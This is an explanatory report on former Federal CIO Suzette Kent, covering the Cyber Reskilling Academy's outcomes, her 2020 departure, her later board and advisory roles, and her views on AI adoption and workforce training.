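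Kent acknowledged that cyber defense jobs were often at lower grades. She said the administration was looking at options through OPM, such as counting the knowledge graduates brought from their old fields as well as their years of experience. Temporary assignments to cyber teams were another possibility. OPM then planned a nine-month job rotation for graduates. With the three months of training, that would have made a year, about the same as the 52-week minimum, though it is unclear whether OPM meant to count the training. In March 2020 an OMB official still said such a program might be needed, so the rotation had probably not started.

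Kent lacked the power to make a bigger change to the General Schedule, which rests on a principle of equal pay for equal work that Congress wrote into law in 1949. In *Issues of Merit* (2020), the newsletter of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which oversees the fairness of the civil service, James Read compared the General Schedule with the military and the Foreign Service, where rank belongs largely to the person. People in those services can usually change jobs without losing pay, but in return they have less control over where they work and what they do.

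The academy's organizers could have foreseen that some graduates would have to take a pay cut to move into an entry-level cyber job, since the pay rules were decades old. About two-thirds of the applicants to the first cohort held grades GS-12 to GS-15, according to GovLoop. Most of the other roughly 500 applicants were presumably at lower grades. If the academy had admitted more of them, more graduates could have taken an entry-level job without losing pay.

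### Was it a success?

In August 2019, Kent told reporters that the goal of the Cyber Reskilling Academy had been to find out whether the program worked and whether employees were interested, and that the answer was yes, according to FEDmanager's *Cyber Reskilling Academy Reports Success*. She also said that her team had not been "out shopping" for people to fill particular vacancies.

The plan had sounded more ambitious in April, when MeriTalk's *Federal Cyber Reskilling Academy Kicks Off Program* reported that agencies were to sponsor the program and hire people who finished it. But Kent had called the academy an experiment from the start, and its website said that it did not guarantee anyone a job. The academy showed that employees were interested and could learn quickly, but it mostly failed to fill cyber vacancies.

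"It was a beautiful experiment," said Dorothy Aronson, who helped lead the CIO Council's workforce committee, in Federal Times' *Workforce leaders hope to solve cyber reskilling challenges* (2019). "At the end, could they get hired? No." Her co-leader, Jason Gray, said that two employees were going through background checks for related jobs and that one had a temporary assignment. Even if these three were separate from the four in the second cohort, only seven of the 50 students had moved or were about to.

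When Kent left, former Air Force deputy CIO Bill Marion named the academy as one of her two key accomplishments but conceded that some people might question its success, Federal News Network reported. In February 2020, however, he had promoted a different approach at the Air Force. The academy picked people with technical aptitude, while the Air Force's "Digital U" program offered technical training to everyone, from flight-line technicians to financial managers, according to FCW's *Air Force touts Digital U tech reskilling effort* (2020). Digital U was closer to the wide retraining that Kent had called for in her AI speeches. Her academy trained 50 people, or one for every 8,000 who OMB thought would need new skills.

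The academy stayed small partly for lack of money. Kent wanted to "industrialize" it, either within agencies or through a central program, but it cost more than agencies normally spent on workplace training, and she said some of their training budgets were "very small". In August 2019 officials had not worked out how to pay for expanding it.

### Federal cyber training since 2019

A third cohort doesn't seem to have run, although the CIO Council was considering a larger one in July 2019. In December 2020 the council's website still listed only two cohorts and said the council would evaluate them before deciding what to do next. The current page says the same.

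The administration next proposed an RPA academy to train employees at agencies already adopting the software. An OPM official told Federal Times that those employees could use their new skills immediately. This was a better design because people could learn to manage the bots without leaving their jobs or competing with experienced specialists. It is unclear whether the academy ever opened.

The cybersecurity agency CISA later set up a program much like Kent's, the Federal Cyber Defense Skilling Academy. It gives federal employees full-time online training for cyber roles, and its courses also cover AI.

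GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2025) found that 22 of the 23 civilian agencies it reviewed had programs to recruit, train or keep cyber staff but had not evaluated most of these programs. Only nine agencies had assessed any aspect of their programs' costs, benefits or performance. Most agencies also lacked reliable figures on the size and cost of their cyber workforce. GAO recommended that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that Congress created after Kent's term, address these gaps.

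Kent's call to retrain non-technical as well as technical staff is now closer to official policy. Greg Barbaccia, a later Federal CIO, has said that technical and AI skills will be core competencies for every federal employee, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CIO Says AI, Tech Skills to Become Core Competencies*.

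## Departure in July 2020 and later board and advisory work

Kent announced on June 25, 2020, that she would leave government in July. She has since run her own advisory firm, joined the board of Hancock Whitney and advised several technology companies. Her main argument about AI, close to the one she made in office, is that agencies will get little from the technology unless they also train the people who use it.

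### The announcement

Kent announced her departure to her staff at an OMB team meeting. In a statement, she said she had promised to "give 100 percent" to improving government technology and hoped the results showed it. Russ Vought, OMB's acting director, credited her with a "remarkable impact" on how agencies operate. Neither gave a reason for her departure. The Hill's *Top federal IT official stepping down in July* reports that she did not say where she was going. She told MeriTalk only that her career would always be about large-scale transformation and complex problems.

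Mitchell wrote in *Suzette Kent leaving government in July* that Kent's decision to leave came as a surprise. Her deputy, Maria Roat, had started only weeks earlier, and agencies were still dealing with the pandemic. But the presidential election was a little over four months away. If Trump lost, Kent would probably have only about six more months in the job, since political appointees normally leave when the presidency changes hands. That may have influenced her, though she never said so publicly.

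Her exact last day is unclear. The announcement gave only the month, and her later biographies also say July 2020.

In an interview on the day of the announcement, Kent advised her successor to "keep going, and go faster." She thought the main obstacle was how Congress funds technology. For example, an agency might need three years and $30 million to replace a payroll system. If Congress provides money one year at a time, the agency must start the first stage without knowing whether it can pay for the second. A late or reduced budget could leave it with a half-built system while it still pays to run the old one.

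Kent cited the Technology Modernization Fund and the working capital fund, which lets an agency keep technology money for more than one year, as attempts to solve this problem. She wanted Congress to match its funding to the length of the projects. That would make long projects less risky to start, but it would not have fixed the weak savings estimates that GAO found in the modernization fund's early projects.

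Guy Cavallo, deputy CIO of the Small Business Administration, told MeriTalk that Kent's less visible work included helping the agency make an emergency purchase of computers after it had nearly quadrupled in size to handle pandemic relief loans. Tony Scott, Kent's predecessor, advised her to "take a couple of months and breathe."

### Who took over

Roat had been the SBA's CIO before she became Kent's deputy. Mitchell and The Hill both expected her to fill in as Federal CIO. Kent said she was confident in Roat, in Grant Schneider, the government's chief information security officer, and in Jordan Burris, her chief of staff. Scott described Roat and Schneider as leading the work in the interim.

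Clare Martorana became Federal CIO in 2021, under President Biden. Greg Barbaccia, who held the post in the second Trump administration, left in August 2026, and the White House has chosen Carter Farmer, the Environmental Protection Agency's CIO, to replace him, according to FedScoop's *EPA CIO Carter Farmer picked to be the new federal CIO* (2026).

### Advisers and directors

Kent's later biographies list many "boards", a word that covers two quite different jobs. One is company director. Shareholders elect directors, who vote on the company's major decisions and can dismiss its chief executive. The law requires directors to inform themselves before they decide and to put the company's interests ahead of their own, and shareholders can sue those who don't.

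An adviser has none of these powers. A company's directors can block the purchase of a competitor. Its advisory board can say that the price is too high, but the company can ignore this advice. Advisers may have contractual duties, such as keeping secrets, but they do not share the directors' responsibility for running the company.

Kent is known to sit on only one company's board of directors, Hancock Whitney's. Her main job is chief executive of Kent Advisory Services, which dates from 2020 and advises public and private organizations on "strategic transformation work", according to her OECD biography. The firm has not published a client list, so it is hard to know its size or how much of its work involves AI.

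She is also on the National Board of the LSU Foundation, a nonprofit that raises money for Louisiana State University, where she studied. The foundation's biography says she is particularly interested in industry partnerships and programs that prepare students for work. Other biographies misleadingly say she serves on the board of "a public university". The LSU Board of Supervisors governs the university, and the foundation is a separate organization.

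In March 2022 Kent became a senior adviser in the technology practice of Beacon Global Strategies, a Washington firm that advises companies on national security. She later joined the advisory board of SkillStorm, a Florida company that trains and recruits technology workers. ExecutiveGov's *Suzette Kent to Assist SkillStorm with Fostering Tech Talent on Advisory Board* is undated, but it dates the Beacon appointment to "in March", so the SkillStorm role almost certainly began in 2022.

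According to the same article, Kent had advisory roles "on the boards of companies like UiPath and Rubrik". UiPath sells robotic process automation (RPA) software, and Rubrik sells software for backing up and protecting data. Both have since gone public. Hancock Whitney tells shareholders about its directors' other public company directorships, and in March 2026 it listed none for Kent. So she was not a director of either company at that point, though she may still have been advising them.

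Kent also joined an AI risk management center at stackArmor, a cloud security company, according to GovConWire's *Former Federal CIO Suzette Kent Named to stackArmor’s AI Risk Management CoE*. The center aims to help public agencies adopt AI securely. Roat, her former deputy, is a member too.

| Organization | Kent's role | Start | Does it continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Advisory Services | Chief executive | 2020 | Yes, as of March 2026 |
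| Hancock Whitney | Director | October 22, 2020 | Yes, term ends in 2027 |
| LSU Foundation | National Board member | Unclear | Probably |
| Beacon Global Strategies | Senior adviser | March 2022 | Unclear |
| SkillStorm | Advisory board member | 2022 | Unclear |
| UiPath and Rubrik | Adviser | By 2022 | Unclear |
| stackArmor | Member of AI risk center | Unclear | Unclear |

Companies announce new advisers for publicity but rarely announce when one leaves. A speaker biography for a 2026 US Chamber of Commerce Foundation event says that Kent advises "multiple emerging AI companies". It doesn't name them, and it is unclear whether they include any of the companies in the table.

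### Kent's work at Hancock Whitney

Kent joined the boards of the Gulf Coast bank Hancock Whitney and its parent company on October 22, 2020, about three months after she left government. The two boards have the same members. In the announcement, reposted as Talent4Boards' *Hancock Whitney appoints Suzette Kent to the Boards of Directors* (2020), chairman Jerry Levens cited her experience with technology and large changes in "complex and highly-regulated environments". Hancock Whitney had $35.5 billion in assets at the end of 2025.

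The board had 15 directors in March 2026. All except the chief executive were independent, meaning they did not work for the bank and met the stock exchange's rules on ties to it. Directors serve three-year terms, and about a third come up for election each year. Kent's term ends in 2027. She was 58, so the bank's retirement rule, which applies only after a director's 72nd birthday, won't prevent her from standing again. She received $87,500 in fees and about $80,000 in shares for her work in 2025.

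She sat on three committees:

- The Compensation Committee decides how the bank pays its top executives and oversees its plans for staff.
- The Corporate Governance and Nominating Committee, of which she was vice chair, looks for new directors and recommends whether current ones should stand again.
- The Executive Committee can use most of the board's powers between full meetings. It met three times in 2025.

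The Board Risk Committee has the main responsibility for technology risk, and Kent was not among its eight members. The committee reviews how the bank manages many kinds of risk, including those from cyberattacks, technology and AI.

Suppose the bank wants to use generative AI to draft replies to customers. Managers would run the project and look for risks, such as replies that give the wrong interest rate or reveal another customer's balance. The bank's chief risk officer reports to the Board Risk Committee every quarter, and the committee could ask how often such errors happen and who checks the replies. If the matter went to the full board, Kent could question the managers and vote like any other director.

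Her committees have a smaller, indirect influence. The compensation committee deals with risks that come from pay, so it could object to a bonus that rewarded managers for launching the AI tool quickly whether or not it worked. The governance committee could look for new directors who understand AI.

It is a little odd that Kent is not on the risk committee. The bank lists each director's areas of expertise, and only Kent's include cybersecurity or AI. It also says that she adds "significant technology expertise" to the board. There may be good reasons for this. The committee also covers loans, liquidity and legal risk, and the board has designated three committee members as risk management experts. According to the bank, the full board has also spent significant time on cyber and technology risks, most recently on the growing use of generative AI, so Kent has had opportunities to contribute.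 Still, being the bank's best-known technologist does not mean that she supervises its use of AI.

### What Kent has said about AI since 2020

Most of Kent's public comments on AI since leaving office have been about how organizations adopt it. When she joined SkillStorm's board, she argued that shortages of workers in fields such as cybersecurity and data analytics made it harder for governments and companies to modernize. At stackArmor, she hoped the new center would produce tools that let agencies "confidently scale AI capabilities".

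She also discussed responsible AI on *Floating Points*, a podcast from Codeium, a company that made AI coding tools. The topics included bringing more people into technology decisions and the long-term effects of choices about data. The second topic continues her 2019 argument that AI depends on good data.

Her most detailed recent comments date from spring 2025, when the second Trump administration was cutting the federal workforce. At a forum in Washington on March 13, she criticized agencies for running technology projects "in silos", according to FedScoop's *Agency IT shouldn’t be siloed, former Trump federal CIO says* (2025). She wanted shared services to be the default and agencies to invest together in tools they all need.

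If 20 agencies each buy their own payroll system, for example, they have to write 20 business cases, run 20 security reviews and train staff on 20 products. With one shared system, they could do most of that work once. The same reasoning applies to an AI tool that searches documents or answers employees' routine questions.

Sharing has disadvantages too. If a shared payroll system fails, employees at all 20 agencies may not get paid. And if agencies cannot leave the system, its provider has little reason to improve it. Kent warned of "stagnation" and said the way government pays for shared services "does not incentivize innovation". For instance, a provider that collects a fixed fee per employee earns the same amount whether or not the service gets better. She wanted agencies to have enough technical talent to recognize what isn't working and withdraw it.

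Her call to stop "letting everybody chart their own course" doesn't fit easily with the freedom her own Cloud Smart policy gave agencies. The two ideas are compatible if agencies share common functions such as payroll and choose for themselves where their needs are unusual, but she does not seem to have said which functions she thinks agencies should share. She admitted to "some fallacies" in the government's earlier attempts to justify investments agency by agency.

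Kent illustrated the need for change with a story from the start of her term, when someone put 300 pages of paper on her desk and told her to fill them out. Turning those pages into an online form would be slightly better, but Kent wanted agencies to ask how they could "leap forward" with modern technology. In this case, that might mean not asking for information the government already has.

Three weeks later she spoke about the federal workforce at an online meeting of ACT-IAC (2025), a group of government and industry technologists. MeriTalk's undated report of an ACT-IAC event is probably about this talk. Kent said that the administration wanted a smaller workforce, fewer contractors, more commercial software, and wide use of automation and AI. She didn't attack these goals, although she acknowledged "a little bit of chaos right now". She argued that they all depended on employees who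 could use the new tools, and called training the "foundational linchpin".

She also argued that organizations with a lot of "technical debt" often have "knowledge debt" as well. Technical debt is the work an organization creates for itself by putting off repairs and upgrades. Knowledge debt builds up similarly when employees don't learn new skills. Kent said she sometimes found that the government had great tools but gave people no way to keep learning how to use them.

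She said a 2020 study found that introducing advanced technology without training people can harm performance and create new problems. MeriTalk doesn't name the study, so its evidence is hard to judge, but the claim is plausible. For example, if an agency gives its caseworkers an AI tool that summarizes applications for benefits, a caseworker who doesn't know that the tool sometimes leaves out important facts may reject a valid claim. If the applicant appeals, a second employee has to review the whole file.

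In 2025, Kent mainly wanted to train employees who already understood an agency's mission to use new tools in their current work. Because they would not need new positions, this approach avoids the pay problem that held back the Cyber Reskilling Academy. She also said that training could not be "just a one-time project", as the academy effectively was when it ended after two cohorts.

Paying for training is the hard part. In 2019 Kent described some agencies' training budgets as very small. A smaller workforce may need training even more because each person has more to do, but that also leaves them less time to attend. Kent does not seem to have said how much training would cost or what agencies should give up to provide it.

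It is unclear whether Kent spoke at AI+Work, a US Chamber of Commerce Foundation event held on May 27, 2026. The foundation prepared a speaker biography for her, but she is not on the available versions of the agenda or speaker list. Both were subject to change, and one session, on the next three years of AI and work, had no speakers listed yet. Sondberg's (2026) recap doesn't mention her either. According to the recap, speakers stressed lifelong learning and said that using AI more is not the same as benefiting from it, which is similar to what Kent had said a year earlier.
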